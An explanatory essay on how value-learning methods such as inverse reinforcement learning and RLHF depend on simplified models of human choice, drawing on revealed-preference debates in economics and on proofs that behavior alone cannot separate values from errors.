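# How researchers' simplified models of human behavior shape the values AI systems learn

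## What must a system assume about people in order to learn their values?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behavior, choices or statements, so that a machine can act on it. Researchers use it because many goals are hard to write down. A programmer can train a system to play chess by giving it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but no one has an equally short rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. So researchers collect evidence about people and have an algorithm fit a *reward function* to it. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and it formally represents what a person wants.

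No one can observe a reward function directly. Researchers see only behavior, such as a driver turning left or a rater clicking on the second of two pictures. To infer a reward function from that behavior, they have to assume a rule, called the *behavior model*, for how wants turn into actions. It specifies, for example, which options the person had in mind, how often they make mistakes, and which of their habits count as mistakes. A different behavior model can yield different values, sometimes while fitting the data equally well.

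### Three kinds of evidence

An *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what someone did, such as how they drove, walked or cooked. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behavior by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published real-world use of IRL. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

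Comparing behaviors is easier for people than demonstrating them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched two short clips of behavior and marked the better one. They could also mark the clips as equal or say they could not compare them. Pairs they could not compare were excluded from the data. A *reward model* is a network trained on such judgments to score outputs. Chatbot developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

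Surveys, or preference elicitation, require a behavior model even though respondents report what they want, because answering a question is also behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, made roughly in line with the person's reward function. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between "off" and doing nothing. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, so the researcher must also specify which robot paths it stands for. For a survey answer, the researcher must likewise specify what else the respondent could have said and what the chosen answer means for how a machine should act.

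### From wants to actions and back

Most IRL research describes a person's situation as a *Markov decision process*. At each moment the world is in some *state* (the position and heading of a car, say), the person takes an *action* (turns the wheel), and the world moves to a new state with some probability. The reward function R assigns a number to each step. A *policy* specifies how likely the person is to take each action in each state. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

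A behavior model turns a reward function into a policy. Value learning inverts the model: it starts from the policy, or samples of it, and looks for rewards that would have produced it. In the Bayesian version, the probability of a reward function given the behavior is proportional to

P(behavior | R) × P(R).

The first factor is the behavior model, and the data affect the answer only through it. The second factor is what the researcher believed beforehand.

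Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most IRL algorithms rest on one of three behavior models. The simplest is *optimality*, under which the person never takes an inferior action:

P(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) is the highest Q available in s.

One slip contradicts this model outright, so many researchers prefer *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance:

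P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over all available actions b.

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they approach optimality.

*Maximal causal entropy* changes what the person is trying to achieve. They pick the policy that maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α·H(sₜ) ) ], summing over time steps t,

where H(s) is the entropy of their choice in state s, a measure of how spread out it is, and α is a weight. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form again, with 1/α in place of β and with a Q that allows for randomness in later choices as well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with two train journeys. One is direct. The other has several changes and is slightly faster if the traveler makes every connection, slower if they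 miss one. A flawless traveler might take the connections, while an ordinary one may well go direct, and the entropy term roughly captures that preference for plans that survive mistakes.

In a one-off choice there is no future to plan for, and the two noisy models coincide. With only two options, A and B, they reduce to the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / ( exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)) ) = σ( β·(r(A) − r(B)) ),

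where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The 2017 clip experiments used it with β fixed at 1, and compared it to chess ratings, where a difference in points estimates one player's chance of beating another. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical way to build a reward model.

The reward gap inferred from someone's choices depends on the β the researcher assumes. Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is very nearly 1, so β times the reward gap is about 1. If the researcher assumes β = 1, A is worth 1 more than B. If the researcher assumes β = 2, which describes a more reliable chooser, A is worth only 0.5 more. The data determine the product of β and the reward gap, but not either one separately. They also don't determine the absolute level of the rewards,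 since adding 100 to both leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

### Where the researcher chooses

Besides the rationality parameter, researchers choose the *features*, the properties of an option on which the learned reward may depend. Many IRL methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, so the learned reward can reflect a traveler's liking for shade only if those features include shade or something correlated with it.

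The *choice set* is the set of options a person is assumed to have considered. In a comparison, those options are shown on the screen, but in a demonstration the researcher has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans explain that if a system assumes people can take an action that is actually unavailable to them, it may conclude that they strongly value not taking it. Wrong assumptions about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew this will conclude that they wanted the walk rather than a drink there.

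A system must also assume something about what people are judging when they compare options. The 2017 experiments added up the reward within each clip without discounting, which, according to a footnote, could amount to modeling raters as indifferent to when things happen. The simulated raters in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follow a different rule, because labels based on summed reward do not match human judgments. Bradley-Terry also requires that each option have a score that does not depend on what it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this independence assumption explicitly for pairs of generated images. The assumption allows a reward model to score an image alone.

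A system must assume what the noise in people's choices represents, as well as how much of it there is. Suppose the person in the calculation picks B the other 27% of the time. Early work on Bayesian IRL treated such choices as errors of optimization. Rawat and Rust explain that economists using the same formula usually suppose that the person chose correctly each time, for reasons that the person could see and the researcher could not. If the choices of B are mistakes, a helpful machine should avoid repeating them, but if they are preferences, it should serve them, and to do that it would need to see the reasons.

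Some departures from optimal behavior, such as overweighting the present or disliking risk, are too regular to treat as noise, and a researcher may write a correction for them into the model. A less direct method is to adjust β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with each response being judged, whereas earlier methods set one value for a whole type of feedback or scenario. Both approaches require someone to specify the bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines the prior question of whether a user's bias can be identified from behavior at all.

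The last assumption is that different people's judgments can be pooled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the assumptions of Bradley-Terry, along with transitive preferences and a single scalar reward, and notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. Pooling can hide how divided raters are. The 73% preference for A could come from a hundred raters who each lean mildly toward A, or from 73 who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B. The pooled model gives both groups a reward gap of 1, which doesn't match the preferences of any rater in the divided group.

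### Simplified on purpose, or wrong

Researchers know that these models are false. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, with no claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. A deliberate simplification like this is an *idealization*. *Misspecification* means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces how people really choose. An idealization usually introduces some misspecification, but misspecification can also arise without anyone noticing, as when nobody realizes that the café was closed. Skalse and Abate think that some misspecification will always remain, except in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

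In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate define precisely which mismatches between a person's behavior and the researcher's model of it do damage. Let g be the way the person's true reward R produces behavior and f the way the researcher assumes it does. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The mismatch is harmless if the same policies are optimal under R′ and R or, on a stricter standard, if both rewards give the same ranking of all policies.

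A wrong β can leave a system's choices unchanged or distort them. If a person's true β is 2 and the researcher assumes 1, every inferred reward gap is twice its true size, but the ranking of options stays the same. The same person might instead compare films carelessly (β = 1) and medicines carefully (β = 2), and choose the favored option 73% of the time in both cases. A researcher who assumes one β for both will infer equal reward gaps, although the gap between the medicines is half the gap between the films. A system that has to trade films against medicines will therefore weigh them incorrectly. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-developed the reward-rational framework, calls the noisy-rationality model useful but "completely wrong" and warns that even a tiny error in certain places can be catastrophic for the learned reward.

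### Why a wrong model can look right

Steinhardt and Evans explain why such errors often do not show up in testing. Machine learning is good at predicting what can be checked against data, which here means people's actions. Values are a hidden variable, included in the model to explain those actions. Training makes the predictions of actions more accurate but does not directly correct the model's estimate of the values.

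Their example is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would pull it below 99%, and the wrong theory would then score higher on the usual measure, predictive accuracy. The error shows only when conditions change. For example, if the person is offered a shortcut to the goal, the first system predicts that they will carry on with the boring task.

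Steinhardt's companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, describes the same failure when the data omit a relevant variable. A model infers how much consumers value different drinks. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the preference to a recorded variable that correlates with the weather. It may also become less certain about everyone's tastes, or estimate the values of all the drinks as closer together so that noise can explain the switching. Each of these improves the fit but misrepresents what people want. A larger sample does not fix the problem. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however many points are added, and its slope depends on which part of the curve the points came from.

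Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that, in a real version of the 100-day case, the details would reveal the person's goal. A student cramming for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure, so the correct theory should predict better. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, and point to language modeling, where models built around grammatical structure did worse than models that ignored it. Much larger neural networks, which also have no built-in grammar trees, have since replaced the winning models. A reader who commented on Steinhardt's essay went further, arguing that a capable enough system would not keep using a straight line but would try other kinds of model until one fitted.

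That is a good answer, but it helps only when the rival models make different predictions. In those cases, it should work better with systems far more capable than those of the 2010s.

### The first item on the list

A shopper chooses between two brands of coffee in an online store. Brand A always appears first, and the shopper picks it 73% of the time. Let d be how much more the shopper values A than B, and let k be the pull of the first position, whatever stands there. With β = 1,

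P(picks A) = σ(d + k) = 0.73, so d + k = 1.

The shopper may prefer A, with d = 1 and k = 0. They may have no preference and click on whatever is on top, with d = 0 and k = 1. They may even prefer B a little, with d = −0.5 and k = 1.5. All three accounts predict the same 73%, so even with unlimited data of this kind, no algorithm could determine which is correct. Researchers describe this by saying that d is not *identifiable*.

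The obvious remedy is to vary the order. The shopper picks A with probability σ(d + k) when A comes first and σ(d − k) when B comes first, so the store can solve for d and k from the two measured rates. If A gets 73% in both positions, only the brand affects the choice. If A gets 73% when first and 27% when second, only position does. If the figures are 73% and 50%, d and k are both 0.5.

The store cannot tell from the clicks whether k belongs among the shopper's values. The experiment did not establish that d is the preference and k the distortion, though that reading seems natural. Some people would rather take the first acceptable coffee than spend another minute comparing, so they value the top position as they would a shorter queue. Others click on the top item out of inattention and would be annoyed to learn of it. Both kinds of shopper can produce 73% and 27%. The store could ask them,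 but that assumes that what people say about their clicks should count for more than the clicks.

A decision of this sort is a *normative assumption*, which settles whether something is a value or a mistake when observation cannot. Steinhardt and Evans raise the same problem about a long-term smoker, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone cannot separate values from errors. The assumption matters in practice if, for example, the shopper with the 73% and 27% hands the job to a software agent. If being swayed by position is a mistake, the shopper is indifferent between the brands and the agent should buy the cheaper one. If the shopper values position, the agent should buy whichever brand the store chooses to list first.

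## Why did economists come to doubt that choices reveal preferences?

In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by supposing that each person ranks the things they could buy and takes the best one they can afford. They often wrote this ranking as a *utility function*, which gives each option a number, much as a reward function does. No one could observe these numbers, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed deriving the laws of consumer demand without them, from restrictions on what people visibly choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) quotes his aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis."

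Samuelson's central restriction is now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If someone picks x when they could have had y, they should not pick y on another occasion when they could have had x. Write C(menu) for what a person picks from a menu. A diner with

C({soup, salad}) = soup

C({soup, salad, pie}) = salad

breaks the axiom. The short menu puts soup above salad and the long one puts salad above soup, though all that changed was the arrival of a pie the diner didn't want. Picking soup or pie from the long menu would have been fine.

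If a person faces every possible menu of two or three options and never breaks the axiom, they choose as if they had a complete ranking and always took the top item. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger axiom has the same implications for demand as utility theory, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. The research program was meant to eliminate utility, but it gave economists the tools to calculate it. Economists now fit a utility function to the choices they have seen and use it to predict choices they haven't, which is close to what an IRL algorithm does with a reward function.

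### The last apple

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that no one can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values. His best-known example has the same form as the soup and salad. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices violate the weak axiom even though there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

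A Boltzmann model can't describe her choices either, because it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever other options are available. Suppose she leaves a last apple nine times out of ten. With β = 1, the model gives taking an apple a utility about 2.2 lower than taking nothing (the natural logarithm of 9). It then predicts that with two apples in the basket she will still take nothing 9 times in 11 (82%), so a household robot relying on it would stop offering her fruit.

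In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what the person knows. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. They don't want cocaine in either case, but they would have learned something about their host from the offer.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, resolve the apple case by adding to the theory a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that a norm forbids choosing from it. A person's choice must then rank at least as high as every permitted option, but not necessarily as high as the forbidden ones. The guest's list has one pair, which forbids the apple when it is the last one. Leaving the last apple is then no longer evidence about whether she likes apples, and taking one from the fuller basket shows that she does, so her two choices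 no longer contradict each other.

This works, but Sen's point largely stands, because someone who knows about table manners has to supply the list. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the norms leave at least one permitted option on each menu, so an analyst could make any behavior count as consistent by declaring every unchosen option forbidden.

Economists can handle the tea case by treating tea with someone who keeps cocaine and tea with someone who probably doesn't as different options. But if they treat the options on every new menu as new, no two menus share an option, and no pattern of choices can violate the axiom.

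### What people think they are choosing

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. The walk to the closed café was one example. Beck gives another, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Hausman thinks of a preference as a mental ranking that reflects everything the person considers relevant, and which produces a choice only in combination with beliefs. Economists often explain a purchase by a preference, but Beck objects that if "preferred" just means "chose", they are saying that people chose something because they chose it.

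Many economists are untroubled by this. "The Case for Mindless Economics," a 2008 essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that economic models predict choices and make no claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. Beck calls the essay the most infamous endorsement of the view that preferences are just patterns in choice.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) takes a more conciliatory position. Thoma accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. If the economist describes what Sam chose as "a spoonful of what Sam took to be avocado", the preference can still be a pattern in Sam's choices. One advantage is that economists don't have to wait for psychologists to settle how people decide.

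Thoma also argues from the example of someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next because they have an important meeting on the second day and want steady nerves. To treat these choices as consistent, the economist has to rank coffee on a quiet day against tea before a meeting, though the drinker may never have thought of them that way. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she recommends first finding the pattern in the choices and then asking which mental states explain it.

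Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection about explanation by arguing that economists can explain choices by unifying them, without naming a cause. Beck is not persuaded by the revival. He points out that one can define a preference as whatever inner state plays the right causal role in producing choices. That definition also leaves the psychological details open, while still treating preferences as causes of choices.

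Thoma's position seems reasonable for an economist who wants to predict purchases, but it is less useful for value learning. If a preference is only a pattern in what someone does, then a machine that satisfies the preference merely continues the pattern. In this sense, even the inattentive shopper prefers the top item. Whether an agent *should* act on that preference is a question about the shopper's welfare, which economists have found harder to answer.

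### What is the mug worth?

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses this result to introduce the problem. Being given a mug first seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the data don't show whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low.

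*Behavioral welfare economics* is the attempt to work out what makes people better off when their choices shift in this way. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start by distinguishing between the objects people choose and what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as how a shop displays its goods, that can affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. They count one object as better than another only if the person's choice between them doesn't change with the conditions.

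A person with both of the median valuations would choose the mug over $2, and $9 over the mug, in either version of the task, so the mug is better for them than $2 but worse than $9. At $5, they would keep a mug they already had but choose the money if they didn't have one, so the method doesn't rank the mug against $5. Bernheim and Rangel write that the analyst then has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

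One proposal for reducing the ambiguity is to discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention, their use of information or their ability to act as they intended. The mug is worth $3.12 if the analyst discards the selling task and $7.12 if the analyst discards the choosing task. The analyst needs other evidence to decide which task caused the impairment.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin ask what more an economist would have to assume to call a choice a mistake. Most of their examples involve risk. Suppose a roulette player has just seen red come up five times and pays a dollar to have a $100 prize depend on black instead of red. If we assume that the player prefers more money to less whichever color comes up, and a better chance of winning to a worse one, the payment shows that the player thinks black is more likely. That belief is wrong because both colors are equally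 likely, and with a correct belief the player would have kept the dollar. This conclusion depends on the assumption about money, because a player who paid for the enjoyment of backing black has made no mistake.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a more mechanical method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model to the answers, with one term for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and others for how people distort probabilities. The doctor then resets those terms to the values a perfectly consistent chooser would have and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

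Applied to the mug data, the same approach would estimate loss aversion at about 2.3 (7.12 ÷ 3.12), reset it to 1, and value the mug at $3.12. AI researchers do much the same when they write a known bias into a model of human behavior and have a machine act on the reward function that remains.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues call this family of methods *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to remove the effects of inattention, ignorance, limited reasoning and weak will, and expects to find consistent preferences underneath. Economists use psychology to explain the errors, but no one explains how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

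They test the idea on a cafeteria customer called Joe, adapting an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. Purification requires that the position of the cake would not affect what SuperReasoner takes.

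Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe this. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no reasoning error by following an inclination toward whatever is in front of him. If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing part, and it would be odd to describe his invention as what Joe had wanted all along.

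Some psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect System 2, which a defender might propose as the inner agent, to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. They argue that it evolved later, apparently to help System 1 when it runs into difficulty.

Critics of purification accept it in easy cases. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and a customer who pays more for the same supply has surely made a mistake. The analyst can check that choice against a ranking by price, but has no similar ranking for checking a choice between cake and fruit.

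Hausman had defended a qualified version of purification. He thinks that once the analyst has removed the distortions, people's preferences are usually good evidence of what would make them better off, though he doesn't think satisfying preferences is the same thing as making people better off. In his published reply, he argued that purification requires no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts about the actual Joe are evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and Joe can confirm or dispute this. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options "without bias".

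Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, responded by describing Joe's character in more detail. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can follow resolutions too rigidly. In the cafeteria, he chooses the cake. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted that too. Treating the Joe at the mirror as the real one assumes what needs to be shown. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

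Economists are equally doubtful that experiments can be unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one when they see both together but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither way of asking is obviously biased.

Hausman's argument seems stronger when a person's regrets are consistent. Someone who regrets eating cake every evening and has never regretted eating fruit has given real evidence about what matters to them, and an imagined regret about missing the cake doesn't cancel it. Infante and colleagues' argument is stronger for people with mixed regrets, who are probably common.

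*Procedural rationality* means reasoning well, while *structural rationality* means having attitudes that fit together. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by arguing that structural rationality can support it without any inner agent. Economists could then judge Joe's preferences by their consistency without having to find a perfect reasoner inside him, which answers the complaint about psychology. But always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are both consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which preference Joe should have.

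### Prices from a social security number

Joe knows what he cares about and has trouble only with the weighing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), found signs that people sometimes have no settled valuation until someone asks for one. They showed 55 business students six products without mentioning prices. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

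These students may not have known what keyboards cost. So in the next experiment the researchers used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and played a sample of it to 132 people. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept, in nine rounds with noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not close over the rounds.

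The prices were otherwise sensible, in that people wanted more money for longer noises, about 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Competition didn't remove the effect of the initial question. When 53 students were first asked about either 10 cents or a dollar and then bid against one another in small groups, the bids drew closer together within each group but settled at different levels across groups. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the groups that started from 10 cents and 59 cents in those that started from a dollar.

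Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. An irrelevant number influences their first answer, and they then keep their later answers consistent with that first one. This is a problem for revealed preference because someone who remembers their earlier choices and sticks to them can satisfy the weak axiom even if their first choice was nearly accidental.

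Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reran the noise experiment and reported a much weaker effect in 2014, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The arbitrariness also seems to lie mainly in how people convert their annoyance into money. In a version with longer noises and 90 students, those with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But the number had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

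That is mildly encouraging for systems that learn from comparisons. People may judge consistently which of two experiences is worse even when they can't judge consistently how much worse it is, although a reward function needs both. The encouragement may be limited, though, because Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports three studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

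### The same objections in AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring this dispute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They describe the dominant approach as *preferentist* and break it into four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
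- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences taken together.

They trace the claim about human behavior to revealed preference and find it in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in recommender systems that assume the items users are most likely to click on are the ones they find most rewarding.

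Some of their objections concern errors too regular to count as noise, such as those due to framing, loss aversion and anchoring. If researchers correct for the known biases one by one, the results depend on having thought of all the important ones. Nor can they learn both the biases and the preferences from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

Other objections would apply even to someone who made no errors. Like SuperReasoner, a person may have no complete ranking of their options, and a reward function that gives every option a single number can't represent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving an option a range of values or several separate scores. If the value of cake ranges from 4 to 7 and the value of fruit from 5 to 6, the model can leave the two unranked.

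They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what produced them. A better model would include the concepts people use to evaluate things and how they do or don't trade one value off against another. They still see a place for learned reward functions in narrow tasks, where people are willing to measure everything on one scale.

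For broader systems, they propose instead that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. If an assistant that orders Joe's lunch is meant to satisfy his preferences, its developers have to decide whether to satisfy the ones he has in the cafeteria or the ones he has at the mirror. If it is meant to be a good assistant to someone with conflicting preferences, it might order what he asked for that morning and let him change the order at noon.

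Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim to have settled any point. Under their proposal, the people who negotiate the standards make the normative assumption, rather than the engineer who writes the behavior model. That seems fairer, and it lets people argue for their answers instead of having a machine infer them. But those people will be describing what they want from an assistant, and what they agree to may depend on how the question is worded.

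## Can behavior alone separate what people want from how they err?

In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given a table of what they would do after every possible sequence of observations and a computer fast enough to run any program on that table. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the usual limits on data and computing, and he thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

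Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table can't settle the question by itself. They also argued that it doesn't help to prefer simple explanations, which is how people usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well. (They presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in 2018.)

### Any reward function fits

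Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a behavior model that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. If π is the person's actual policy, the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with it when

p(R) = π.

The learning system is given the exact policy π and has to find the planner p and reward function R that produced it. The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner gives p(R) = π, so π alone rules out no reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that returns π for every reward function. Similarly, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

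A diner named Nora orders dessert whenever a restaurant offers it. She may love dessert and be choosing well. She may want to avoid sugar but give in every time. She may even care only about stamps and be so confused that she orders cake to get them. Her behavior alone can't rule out any of these explanations, because each combines a goal with a way of choosing that leads her to order dessert.

More observation doesn't help, because the policy π already covers every situation. When the behavior model is known, a policy still leaves some questions about the reward function open, but watching the person in new situations can answer many of them. In Bayesian terms, P(behavior | R) has no definite value until someone specifies how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

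### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a machine has to act for Nora without knowing her reward function. Its *regret*, in the technical sense, is the reward it gives up by not following the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where π is now the machine's policy, V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following it, and V*(R) is the highest total available. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

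The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Tom Everitt and colleagues study robots whose reward signal may be faulty. For example, if the reward for standing in the shower looks suspicious, the robot can't play safe by baking cakes instead, because the reward for cakes may be the faulty one.

To see why the bound holds, take any reward function R and its reverse, −R. Suppose total reward under R ranges from m to M, and the machine's policy gets V. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the policy gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m for any policy, so at least one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. If R is the reward function with the widest range, M − m is the largest possible regret.

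In Nora's case, let rewards run from −1 to 1. Always ordering dessert has a regret of 2 if dessert is worth −1 to her and skipping it is worth 1, and never ordering it has the same regret if those values are reversed. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

This is a worst case. A machine that assigns the stamp theory a very low probability can expect to do much better, but the reason for that low probability would have to come from something other than Nora's behavior.

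### Why simple explanations don't help

Machine learning has other theorems like this one, and they usually cause few problems in practice. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people guess 10, because "add two" is simpler than the alternatives. A standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. If the true planner and reward function had the shortest program of all the pairs compatible with the observed behavior, choosing the simplest pair would identify them.

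Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs from the policy alone:

- The indifferent planner follows π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

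They get one more pair by reversing the true one. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to the negative of that function. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the minus signs cancel. So Nora's behavior also fits her wanting the opposite of everything she actually wants and pursuing it in exactly the wrong way.

Suppose the sensible explanation of Nora's behavior is that she would rather skip dessert and is competent at pursuing what she wants, except that she takes any sweet in front of her.

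| Account | Reward for dessert | Reward for skipping | How Nora chooses | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes dessert regardless of reward | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Order dessert |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Skip it |
| Sensible | 0 | 0.5 | Takes the highest reward, except when she sees something sweet | Skip it |
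| Sensible, reversed | 0 | −0.5 | Takes the lowest reward, except when she sees something sweet | Order dessert |

All five accounts predict that Nora will take dessert every time. The greedy account looks harmless for this one choice, since many people who always take dessert do like it. But applied to everything she does, it implies that she wanted to miss every train she missed. The indifferent and greedy accounts imply that she never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy account implies that every choice she makes is one.

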